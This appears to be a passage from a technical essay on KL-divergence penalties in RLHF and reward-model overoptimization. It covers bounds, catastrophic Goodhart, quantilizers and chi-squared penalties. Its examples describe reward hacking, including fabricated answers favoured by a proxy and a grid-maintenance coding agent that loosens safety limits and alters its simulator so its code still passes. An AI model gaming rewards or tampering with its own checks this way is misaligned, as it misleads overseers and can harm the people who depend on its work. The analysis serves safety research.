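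E_π[f] ≤ K/t + (1/t)·log E_ref[exp(t·f)], for every t > 0.

The average on the right depends only on the reference policy, so the limit covers every policy within the budget, whatever algorithm produced it.

Now let f be the error e, and suppose that e is sub-Gaussian with scale σ under the reference policy. The exact condition is that log E_ref[exp(t·e)] is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. The inequality becomes

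gap ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The two terms are equal at t = √(2K)/σ, where their sum is smallest, and so

gap ≤ σ·√(2K).

With σ = 1 and K = 8 nats, the best t is 4, each term is 2, and the gap can't exceed 4. Quadrupling the budget to 32 nats doubles the limit to 8. The limit still holds if K is an average over many prompts with the same σ. It grows with the square root of K, so splitting the budget unevenly across prompts can only lower the average limit.

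By the same formula, a gap of g requires a divergence of at least g²/(2σ²). With σ = 1, a gap of 1 requires at least 0.5 nats, a gap of 2 at least 2 nats, and a gap of 4 at least 8 nats. The minimum KL therefore rises by more with each extra unit of average error, whereas in the school example each extra point of coaching costs the same.

If the proxy is never wrong by more than ε, the scale σ is at most ε. The gap is also at most 2ε for any policy, so the KL limit tightens the bound only below 2 nats. For best-of-n sampling, Youssef Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* gives a sharper term for such errors, 2ε times the largest share of probability that best-of-n can move. This is 0.5ε for the best of 2 and about 1.98ε for the best of 1,000.

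### Gold reward and error as independent normal variables

The simplest case to work out in full has a gold reward and an error that are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The proxy is their sum, so it has variance 2. Exponential tilting shifts a normal distribution without changing its shape, so the proxy's average rises by 2/λ, and the KL divergence is (2/λ)²/(2·2), or 1/λ². Gold reward and error each account for half of the rise.

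| KL budget (nats) | λ | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gap | Limit σ√(2K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 11.31 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 8.00 |

The gap stays below its limit because the proxy combines gold reward and error, so optimizing it uses KL on both. When the two have equal variance, each takes half of the KL. A policy optimized for the error alone could reach the limit. The gap also gets closer to the limit as the proxy gets worse. If gold reward has variance 1 and the error has variance 4, then 8 nats raise the proxy by 8.94 but gold reward by only 1.79, which leaves a gap of 7.16, close to the limit of 8.

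In this model the gap equals the error's variance divided by λ, so doubling λ halves the gap. Doubling the price of coaching likewise halves the number of useless points the school's applicants will buy. When errors are independent and normal, the KL penalty therefore limits gaming as predictably as a manipulation cost does, and a trainer who knew the error's variance could calculate the gap in advance.

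That variance is hard to estimate. A trainer can collect gold labels on responses from the reference policy before training, but the optimal policy at 8 nats has an average proxy score four standard deviations above the reference average. The reference policy reaches such a score about once in 32,000 draws. A few thousand labels provide almost no information about errors at that level, so the trainer has to assume that the error distribution keeps its shape far beyond the data.

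Gold reward never falls in this model, however large the budget, so the measured downturn must have another cause.

Mroueh applies the entropy inequality to the reward itself instead of the error. If the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, its average can rise by at most σ√(2K), which fits the observation that proxy reward grows roughly in line with √KL. A better training algorithm can't raise this limit, because for a given K it depends only on the distribution of rewards under the reference policy. For somewhat heavier (sub-gamma) tails, the limit becomes σ√(2K) + cK, where c measures the extra weight in the tail. The limit on the gap changes in the same way if the error has sub-gamma tails. With σ = 1 and c = 1, it rises from 4 to 12 at 8 nats.

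### Errors with heavy tails

The limit can also disappear. Suppose e is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of it exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Then the average of exp(t·e) is infinite for every positive t, and so is the right-hand side of the entropy inequality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this is more than a weakness of the inequality. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. Their construction takes all responses that score above a threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, for some constant c. Since these responses all score above t, they raise the average proxy reward by about c or more. As t grows, their total probability falls, and the new policy's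 KL from the reference shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t² under the reference policy, and c is 10.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 |
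| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0013 |

Every row raises the proxy reward by at least 10. At a threshold of 10,000, the new policy exceeds the threshold one time in a thousand, and the divergence is

0.001·log(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999·log(0.999),

or about 0.01 nats. If the gold reward is sub-Gaussian with scale 1, a policy that close to the reference can change the average gold reward by no more than 0.15. The policy therefore looks excellent to the reward model and is almost identical in quality to the one the trainer started with. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

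Raising λ doesn't help, because the trainer can still replace the 10 with any larger number and find a policy whose penalty is negligible. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum for any λ, so no optimal policy exists, and Z in the tilting formula is infinite. This failure doesn't occur in Jury's game, because acceptance is worth exactly 2 there. Nobody makes a change that costs more than 2, so a cost that rises with distance always limits how far people move.

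Kwa and colleagues prove that these policies exist but not that training would find them. They think an unconstrained run is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL, which could still bring real improvement. But they expect training that holds KL at a fixed target to lower the quality of most responses in exchange for more extreme scores in a few, though they support this with a simplified argument, not a proof.

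Optimization can also be modeled as a policy that gives only responses whose proxy reward is above some threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of the gold reward and has a heavy enough tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average gold reward back to where it started. Replacing the KL penalty with a filter wouldn't solve the problem in that case.

A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed, and trainers can bound a reward by clipping or rescaling scores to a fixed range. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the reward causes its own errors when extreme outcomes matter. If a trainer clips the profits of a stock-trading agent, for example, the agent can get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

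### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

A reward model with a limited context length can't have strictly heavy-tailed scores, because there are finitely many possible responses and so the scores have a maximum. The practical issue is whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha.

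They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. The Pythia scores looked approximately normal, while the Starling scores were ambiguous because one outlier could have come from a heavy tail. Random tokens are a poor stand-in for a reference policy, so they also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Those scores looked normal, with a longer tail on the low side.

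These tests measure the tail of the proxy reward, not the tail of its error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed proxy reward makes a light-tailed error likely, because a heavy tail in the gold reward would have to cancel any heavy tail in the error. The sample size is a more serious limit, because a policy with a KL budget of 8 nats can concentrate on responses that appear once in tens of thousands of draws, and 16,000 draws barely cover such responses.

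To look further out, they used a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Suppose a policy gives this string 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL is

0.01·(log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats,

and its average reward rises by 0.01·(2.2377 − 0.3329), or about 0.019. (The paper prints 0.0257, which is what its formula would give if it added the two scores instead of subtracting them.) With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could instead give only the top one in 630,000 of Llama's texts, which would raise the reward far more.

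KL therefore makes this exploit almost worthless. But the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and it didn't target strings that combine a very high score with a reasonable probability, which are the ones a heavy tail would contain.

### Errors that depend on the gold reward

With light-tailed errors, independence is enough to guarantee improvement. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by

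exp(proxy/λ) = exp(gold/λ)·exp(error/λ),

up to a constant. If gold reward and error are independent under the reference policy, the second factor has the same average at every level of gold reward and cancels out. The gold rewards of the optimal policy are then distributed exactly as if the trainer had optimized the gold reward directly at the same λ. The error only increases the KL. In the normal model at λ = 0.35, training on gold alone would also raise it by 2.83, but would use 4 nats instead of 8.

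Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the gold reward are independent and light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then the average gold reward grows without limit as λ falls to zero.

They concede that real errors seem to violate independence, and that weaker conditions which sound sufficient aren't. One such condition is that the error averages zero at every level of gold reward. In their counterexample, the gold reward has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exactly right except when the gold reward is between −1 and 1, where its error is normal with variance 4. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with lucky errors. However strictly a trainer selects on the proxy, the average gold reward never passes 1. (Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0, but the selection favours the top of the mediocre range, so the limit is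 1.)

A downturn can also occur without a heavy tail. Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 79.9 per cent of the time, a careful answer 20 per cent and a fabricated answer 0.1 per cent. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and the gold rewards are 0, 1 and −2, so the proxy matches the gold reward except on the fabricated answer. The optimal policies are as follows, with rewards measured as gains over the reference policy.

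| λ | KL (nats) | Share of fabricated answers | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.4% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.5% | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 15% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 6.28 | 93% | 2.66 | −2.00 | 4.66 |

As λ decreases, nearly all the extra probability goes to careful answers at first, and gold reward rises with the proxy. The fabricated answer is too rare to matter until λ is small enough for its higher proxy score to outweigh its rarity. Gold reward then falls, as in the measured curves, because the proxy's error, though bounded, favors a bad response. A check of the proxy on a thousand responses from the reference policy would include about one fabrication.

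Kwa and colleagues offer the same kind of explanation for the downturn that Gao and colleagues measured. They suspect that policies optimized for high error acquire features that people actively dislike, though they don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy tails. Both accounts are compatible with Gao and colleagues' own, since a reward model is most likely to be confidently wrong on responses that are rare in its training data.

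Mroueh derives a formula with a downturn in it. Let π_gold be the policy that would be optimal for the gold reward at the same λ. Under a condition on the proxy's overestimates, the gold gain of the trained policy is at most

σ√(2·KL(π ‖ π_ref)) − δ·KL(π_gold ‖ π_ref),

where σ is the scale of the proxy reward and δ is a positive constant. If the two divergences grow together, this has the same form as the fitted best-of-n curve, a gain proportional to √K minus a loss proportional to K.

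However, the result depends mostly on its condition, which requires the proxy's overestimate, averaged in a particular way, to be at least δ times the KL of π_gold. In the normal model the overestimate is 1/(2λ) and that KL is 1/(2λ²), so δ can't be larger than λ and approaches zero as optimization gets stronger. To get a lasting downturn, Mroueh has to assume that overestimates grow at least in proportion to KL, and the formula doesn't imply that they do.

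### How much data a budget needs

So far we have taken the proxy's errors as fixed, but a trainer can reduce them by collecting more preference data. Aouad and colleagues ask how the KL budget should grow with the number of comparisons, M.

In their model, the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The trainer chooses which pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the future prompts, and the reference policy has no information about the rewards either. Under these assumptions, no policy with a budget of K nats can raise the average gold reward by more than

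σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K follows from the entropy inequality, as before. The part with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The trainer has learned nothing about the other responses, so their expected gold reward is the average. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected maximum of N such draws is at most σ√(2·log N) above the mean.

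Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy whose gain comes within a factor of √2 of the upper limit as the budget and the data grow. They choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair to rank them completely. To answer a prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the suitable responses at random and gives the highest-ranked one, which uses at most K nats. If annotators make random mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry model, ranking responses by how often they win gives the same result but needs more comparisons.

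The formula implies that the KL budget should grow like log M. A smaller budget leaves some of the data unused, and a larger one adds divergence that can't improve the gold reward. Suppose σ = 1 and p = 0.001. Then 30,000 comparisons support a budget of 4.1 nats and a gain of at most 2.87. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises these limits to 6.4 nats and 3.58. Doubling the gain from 3.58 would take about 65 trillion comparisons.

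The proxy that Aouad and colleagues analyse assigns each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so the average gap between proxy and gold reward is zero. In their theory, gold reward levels off but doesn't fall when the KL budget exceeds log M. Their warning that too large a budget risks overoptimization therefore depends on how real reward models differ from this ideal proxy.

To test the data half of the formula, they used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. A 4B reference model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from real user conversations, which they paired into 300 comparisons per prompt. They increased the training data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and optimized against each proxy in two ways, by best-of-n with n up to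 8,192 (about 8 nats) and by exponential tilting. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward at any level of optimization and fitted a straight line to this peak as a function of √log M. The table gives the share of variance each line explains.

| Proxy and labels | Best-of-n | Exponential tilting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.947 |
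| 1.7B, exact labels | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B, exact labels | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The 97 to 99 per cent fit in the paper's abstract is for exact labels only. With noisy labels, which changed the winner in about a third of the 300,000 comparisons, the fits were 95 to 96 per cent.

The results clearly rule out growth as fast as √M or M. For the 0.6B proxy with exact labels and best-of-n, a line in √M explained only 80 per cent of the variance and a line in M only 57 per cent. The results distinguish much less clearly between √log M and log M, which explained 99.2 and 99.0 per cent. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, and no significance test separated the two for that proxy. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M departs from a straight line in log M by only about 4 per cent of its total rise. For the larger proxies with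 exact labels, √log M fitted better by a statistically significant margin.

The experiments have other limits. Aouad and colleagues reweighted the 8,192 responses that the reference model had already written instead of training a policy, and reinforcement learning can move a policy towards text that would never appear in such a sample. In the four prompts they examined, the gold scores also weren't normally distributed. They were skewed towards low values, which limits how far the best responses stand out. The fits describe the height of the gold peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so the advice to let the budget grow like log M rests on the theory.

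If that advice is right, the KL budget differs from a manipulation cost. An applicant pays the same for coaching whether the school has data on a hundred former students or a million, and the school's data affect only how well it sets the pass mark. The best KL budget, by contrast, depends directly on how much the trainer knows about the gold reward.

### When the starting policy is worth preserving

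In Aouad and colleagues' model, the reference policy is no better than a random choice among suitable responses, so a policy that strays beyond the data gives up no advantage. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent whose starting policy performs well enough that changing it can make things much worse. The agent chooses among policies that lead to different outcomes, and a reward function scores only the outcome. Most outcomes in their model are close to worthless, but the starting policy performs far better because an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't do much damage. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold set between these two levels.

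Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward is based on the number of outages and on regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent can loosen the safety limits that trigger them and then change the simulator so that its code still passes.

There is a proven lower limit on how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for a perfect optimizer to stay above the safety threshold. The limit is a KL divergence that measures how hard it is to identify a safe outcome, multiplied by 1/p, where p is the largest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which an agent that knows its environment can bring about any particular outcome. If the threshold is 0.5, random outcomes are worth about 0.01 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison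 between two responses supplies at most one bit, so the trainer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

This result assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the proxy generalize perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. They argue that the required information could still be enormous, because a whole group can be as hard to reach as any single outcome in it. Real reward models generalize in messier ways, and the theorem doesn't show how much that helps.

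Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maximizes the RLHF objective, which is proxy reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the starting policies. They prove that if the starting policies aren't all equally good, then however few bits the proxy may contain, some choice of proxy and penalty strength makes the agent do better than the starting policy. They call this Goldilocks' Law because too much optimization leads to catastrophe and none brings no improvement.

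The tilting formula shows why a small amount of optimization is usually safe. When λ is large, the gold reward changes by approximately the covariance of gold and proxy rewards under the reference policy, divided by λ. If the correlation between the two is ρ and the gold reward has standard deviation s, this comes to

gold gain ≈ ρ·s·√(2K)

for small K. Any proxy that is positively correlated with the gold reward on the reference policy's own responses therefore improves the policy at first. In the normal model, ρ is 0.71 and the formula is exact at every budget. In the example with the fabricated answer, gold reward turns down before the KL reaches 1 nat, even though the proxy's correlation with it is 0.92 at the start. Goldilocks' Law likewise proves that a suitable penalty exists without showing how a trainer could find it.

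## Does a KL cost tell gaming from genuine improvement?

In the earlier example with a careful and a fabricated answer, lowering λ first favoured careful answers, which raised both rewards, and then fabrications, which raised only the proxy. The first change is genuine improvement and the second is gaming. We can't use Hardt and colleagues' game to test whether a cost separates the two, because Jury judges Contestant by his original features, so any move he makes is gaming. In later work on strategic classification, people can improve as well as game, and the outcome depends on how much gaming costs relative to improvement.

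### Effort that games and effort that improves

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) describe a student who divides limited effort among studying, cheating on the test and copying homework answers from the internet. The teacher sees only the test and homework scores, and decides how much each counts towards the grade.

Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to both. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade by 3 points and studying raises it by 2, so the student cheats. If the two scores count equally, studying raises the grade by 2 points and cheating or copying raises it by 1.5, so the student studies. The student also studies at any other weight on the test between one-third and two-thirds.

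If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each score, no grading scheme would work. The student could get the same points from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and would have 20 minutes left over. In general, the teacher can induce a student to do nothing but study if and only if

(study rate/cheating rate on the test) + (study rate/copying rate on the homework) ≥ 1.

The sum is 4/3 when studying adds 2 points and 2/3 when it adds 1.

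Kleinberg and Raghavan extend this to any number of actions and scores. For each action, they calculate the fewest hours of other actions that could replace one hour of it without lowering any score. If that is less than an hour, the agent never takes the action under any rule that rewards higher scores. Otherwise, some weighted sum of the scores makes the agent put all its effort into that action. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to people who only want to pass and may not fully understand the rule.

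The teacher can't change how hard it is to cheat, but she can choose a rule under which cheating is a poor use of effort. A trainer with several reward models could similarly combine them so that a response that does well on all of them can outscore one that exploits a single model. This would change the reward but not the KL penalty.

### Causes and symptoms

Choosing such a rule requires knowing which actions bring real improvement. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the example of a software company that favours job applicants with many open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule encourages improvement. If good engineers just happen to contribute more, applicants can add contributions without becoming better. Miller and colleagues measure the average change in people's true labels after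 they respond to a classifier, and say the classifier encourages improvement if that change is positive and gaming otherwise.

A classifier can encourage improvement even if it uses only a symptom of quality. In one of their models, a feature X causes the true label Y, and Y causes another feature Z. We can think of these as practice, skill and a test score, with random noise added at each step. The classifier rewards only the test score, at one unit per point. People can raise their practice by a and their score by b, at a cost of

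½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²), where C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1.

The best response raises the score by C₁₁ and changes practice, and therefore skill, by −C₁₂. If C₁₁ is 1 and C₁₂ is −0.5, practice makes it easier to raise the score, and people gain half a unit of skill. If C₁₂ is zero instead, they raise the score by the same amount but gain no skill. The classifier is the same in both cases, so whether people game it or improve depends only on the cost function.

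Miller and colleagues also prove that any method that reliably finds a classifier that encourages improvement, whenever one exists, could determine the direction of causation between pairs of variables. Observational data usually can't settle this, though experiments can. They prove the same for methods of constructing an "outcome-monotonic" cost, which is zero for changes that don't raise a person's true quality and rises with the amount of improvement. The KL penalty is easy to calculate because it requires no causal knowledge, only the two policies' probabilities. It applies equally to shifts towards better responses and towards worse ones.

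### Judging people by where they end up

The causal problem is simpler in one respect for a language model, because the gold reward depends on the new response itself. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes gaming from improvement in its definition of a classifier's error. The correct decision depends on people's features before they moved if they only game, and on their features afterwards if they truly improve. RLHF belongs to the second setting, where a move causes an error only if it ends at a point that the classifier wrongly accepts.

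Suppose a school's true standard is 70 and applicants can genuinely raise their scores by up to 5 points. Any pass mark from 70 to 75 then gives no errors, because everyone admitted is qualified and everyone who started out qualified can meet the mark. The school doesn't need to know the standard exactly, but a mark below 70 would admit unqualified people. Attias and colleagues therefore find that improvement favours cautious classifiers. In their experiments on three real datasets and one artificial one, cautious classifiers started with more errors, but these fell quickly as people could improve more, sometimes to zero. *Online Learning with Improving Agents* (2026) gives each label a value and each improvement a cost, which brings the setting closer to graded rewards.

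Even a very small error can be serious if people can find it. In another of their examples, people's positions are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. Those in the middle half can't move, and everyone else can move anywhere. The only truly qualified positions are those in the middle half, except for one unknown point. A learner almost surely never sees that point in its data, so any classifier that accepts much of the middle half has a substantial chance of accepting it too. Attias and colleagues assume that people who can reach several accepted positions choose the worst one. If the classifier accepts the bad point, the whole outer half moves there, so an error about one point leads to the wrong decision about half the population.

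A KL penalty protects against this kind of failure because tilting gives no probability to a mistake that the reference policy never makes. Its protection against rare mistakes depends on how highly the proxy scores them.

### An improvement and an exploit

Suppose the reference policy gives two unusual responses, each 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise gives an ordinary answer with zero reward. The reward model scores both unusual responses at 3. One is an improvement with a gold reward of 3, and the other is an exploit with a gold reward of −3. Tilting at λ = 1 raises the probability of each from 1 to 14.5 per cent, and the average gold reward stays at zero. The table compares this with two cases in which the exploit is 100 times rarer.

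| Exploit's reference probability | Exploit's proxy reward | Improvement's share after training | Exploit's share after training | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 16.8% | 0.2% | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 8 | 13.5% | 20.0% | −0.20 |

When the exploit is initially rare, the penalty works as intended, because nearly all the extra probability goes to the improvement. But if the reward model also overrates the exploit by enough, the exploit becomes more likely than the improvement.

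Since each λ points of extra proxy reward multiply a response's odds against another by e, the exploit catches up with the improvement when its advantage in proxy reward is

λ·log(π_ref(improvement)/π_ref(exploit)).

An exploit that is 100 times rarer therefore needs a proxy advantage of λ·log 100, or about 4.6λ, to offset its rarity. At λ = 1, this requires a proxy reward of 7.6. At λ = 0.05, the value in most of the runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, an advantage of 0.23 is enough. Each further hundredfold drop in the exploit's probability raises the required advantage by only 4.6λ.

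The break-even point also depends on how bad the exploit is. If its gold reward were −30 instead of −3, average gold reward would reach zero when the exploit was still ten times less common than the improvement. The proxy advantage that rarity can offset would fall from 4.6λ to λ·log 10, or 2.3λ. The KL penalty does not adjust for this, because it is the same for a harmless mistake and a disaster if their reference probabilities are equal.

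If the improvement were 100 times rarer instead, with both responses scoring 3, the average gold reward at λ = 1 would be −0.50. This could easily happen in practice, because people often write padded or flattering text and a model trained on human writing already produces it, while an unusually good answer may be rare.

In the classroom, the relative cost of studying and cheating depends on what each involves, but under a KL penalty, the relative cost of an improvement and an exploit depends on how often the reference policy already produces each. The penalty therefore discourages gaming more than improvement only if the reference policy is less likely to game than to improve.

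### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter way to stay close to a reference policy. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible actions by expected utility and chooses at random from a top fraction q of them. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes her results, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses from the top 1 per cent and has an expected cost at most 100 times the reference policy's. This limit holds because no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The designer doesn't need to know in advance what the harm is, only that the reference policy seldom causes it.

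If a response has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, a 0.01-quantilizer produces it at most 1 per cent of the time. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is log 100, or 4.61 nats. A policy limited only by a KL budget of 4.61 nats could produce the same response 57 per cent of the time. The quantilizer limits the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) for every response, while a KL budget limits only the average of the ratio's logarithm, so a policy can use most of the budget on one rare response.

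When the exploit has a reference probability of 0.0001 and a proxy reward of 8, the exploit and the improvement make up the top 1.01 per cent of responses. A quantilizer that samples from this group gives the improvement 99 per cent of the time and the exploit 1 per cent, for an average gold reward of 2.94. The exploit's inflated score puts it at the top of the ranking but doesn't raise its probability relative to the improvement's. The quantilizer's KL divergence is 4.6 nats, nearly three times the 1.6 nats at which the tilted policy had a gold reward of −0.20.

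A quantilizer doesn't separate gaming from improvement any better than KL does. If the exploit is as common as the improvement and scores the same, the quantilizer picks them equally often. If the exploit scores 8, a quantilizer that chooses only from the top 0.01 per cent always picks it. The limit on harm also weakens over repeated decisions, because ten choices by a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as under the reference. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions in the reference tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

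*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely to be safe. It then raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. *When to use quantilization* finds that, in the cases it analyses, plain imitation of the reference is often the best choice, and a quantilizer beats it only if some fairly common actions are much better than average.

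### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared divergence

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines gaming relative to the reference policy, which it calls the base policy. It counts a reward function as a proxy only if the function correlates positively with the gold reward on the states and actions the base policy produces. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less gold reward than the base policy.

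When the exploit is rare and has a proxy reward of 8, the correlation is 0.94, and the tilted policy at λ = 1 has hacked the reward. When the exploit and the improvement are equally common and both score 3, the correlation is zero, so the reward model doesn't qualify as a proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on gold reward that uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1.

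Let R and G be a policy's average proxy and gold rewards, σ_R and σ_G the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy, and ρ the correlation between them. Then

(G(π) − G(π_ref))/σ_G ≥ (1/ρ)·[(R(π) − R(π_ref))/σ_R − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²(π ‖ π_ref))].

Suppose both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy is then ρ times the gold reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the gold reward and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of this remainder by more than √χ², where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The remainder can therefore add at most √(1 − ρ²)·√χ² to the average proxy reward, and any rise beyond that must come from the gold reward.

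The theorem suggests maximizing R(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_R√(1 − ρ²), so the penalty is lighter for a better proxy. In the example with the overrated exploit, this λ is about 0.11. The resulting policy gives the improvement 94 per cent of the time and the exploit 6 per cent, for a gold reward of 2.64. With a KL penalty, no value of λ raises the gold reward above 0.15.

This difference arises because the KL penalty on a response grows with the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), while the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. In the tilted policy at λ = 1, the exploit is about 2,000 times as likely as under the reference. The KL is only 1.6 nats, but χ² is 402. Likewise, in Kwa and colleagues' construction for heavy-tailed errors, the KL shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, but χ² stays close to 100.

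The weak point is the estimate of ρ. Suppose a trainer collects gold labels for 1,000 responses from the reference policy in the same example. Nine times out of ten, the sample contains no exploit, so the proxy matches the gold reward on every sampled response and the estimated correlation is 1. The formula then sets λ to zero, and the policy always gives the exploit, which has a gold reward of −3.

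Laidlaw and colleagues also compare policies by their occupancy measures instead of their action distributions. The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. In a simulation of glucose control for people with diabetes, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the occupancy measure covers that change in glucose. When a model gives a single response to a prompt, the occupancy measure is just the distribution of responses, so the two kinds of penalty are the same.

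They tested these penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average vehicle speed and the gold reward was based on total commuting time. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps to keep highway traffic flowing freely. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of decisions, and in the glucose simulator, it prioritized the cost of insulin. A simple grid world rewarded a robot for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes appeared to be watered from there. The RLHF test used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the gold standard.

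The table gives the median gold reward over five training runs at the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
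| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Most of the further gain came from penalizing the occupancy measure instead of the actions, and the choice between χ² and KL mattered less outside the grid world. In RLHF, the χ² penalty's lead of 0.13 over KL is about half the standard deviation of the KL results, so it could be chance. Na and colleagues found that a χ² penalty beat KL on summaries but lost to it on dialogue. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficients using the gold reward, which a trainer usually can't do, but they found that χ² and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients.

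### A reference that imitates

Quantilizers and the chi-squared bound both rely on the reference policy rarely doing harm. In practice, the reference for a language model is a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a model may give substantial probability to behaviour those people would never show.

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, and the imitator takes it once in 200 times. The KL of the person from the imitator is only 0.005 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. But a trained policy identical to the imitator has zero KL from the imitator and infinite KL from the person.

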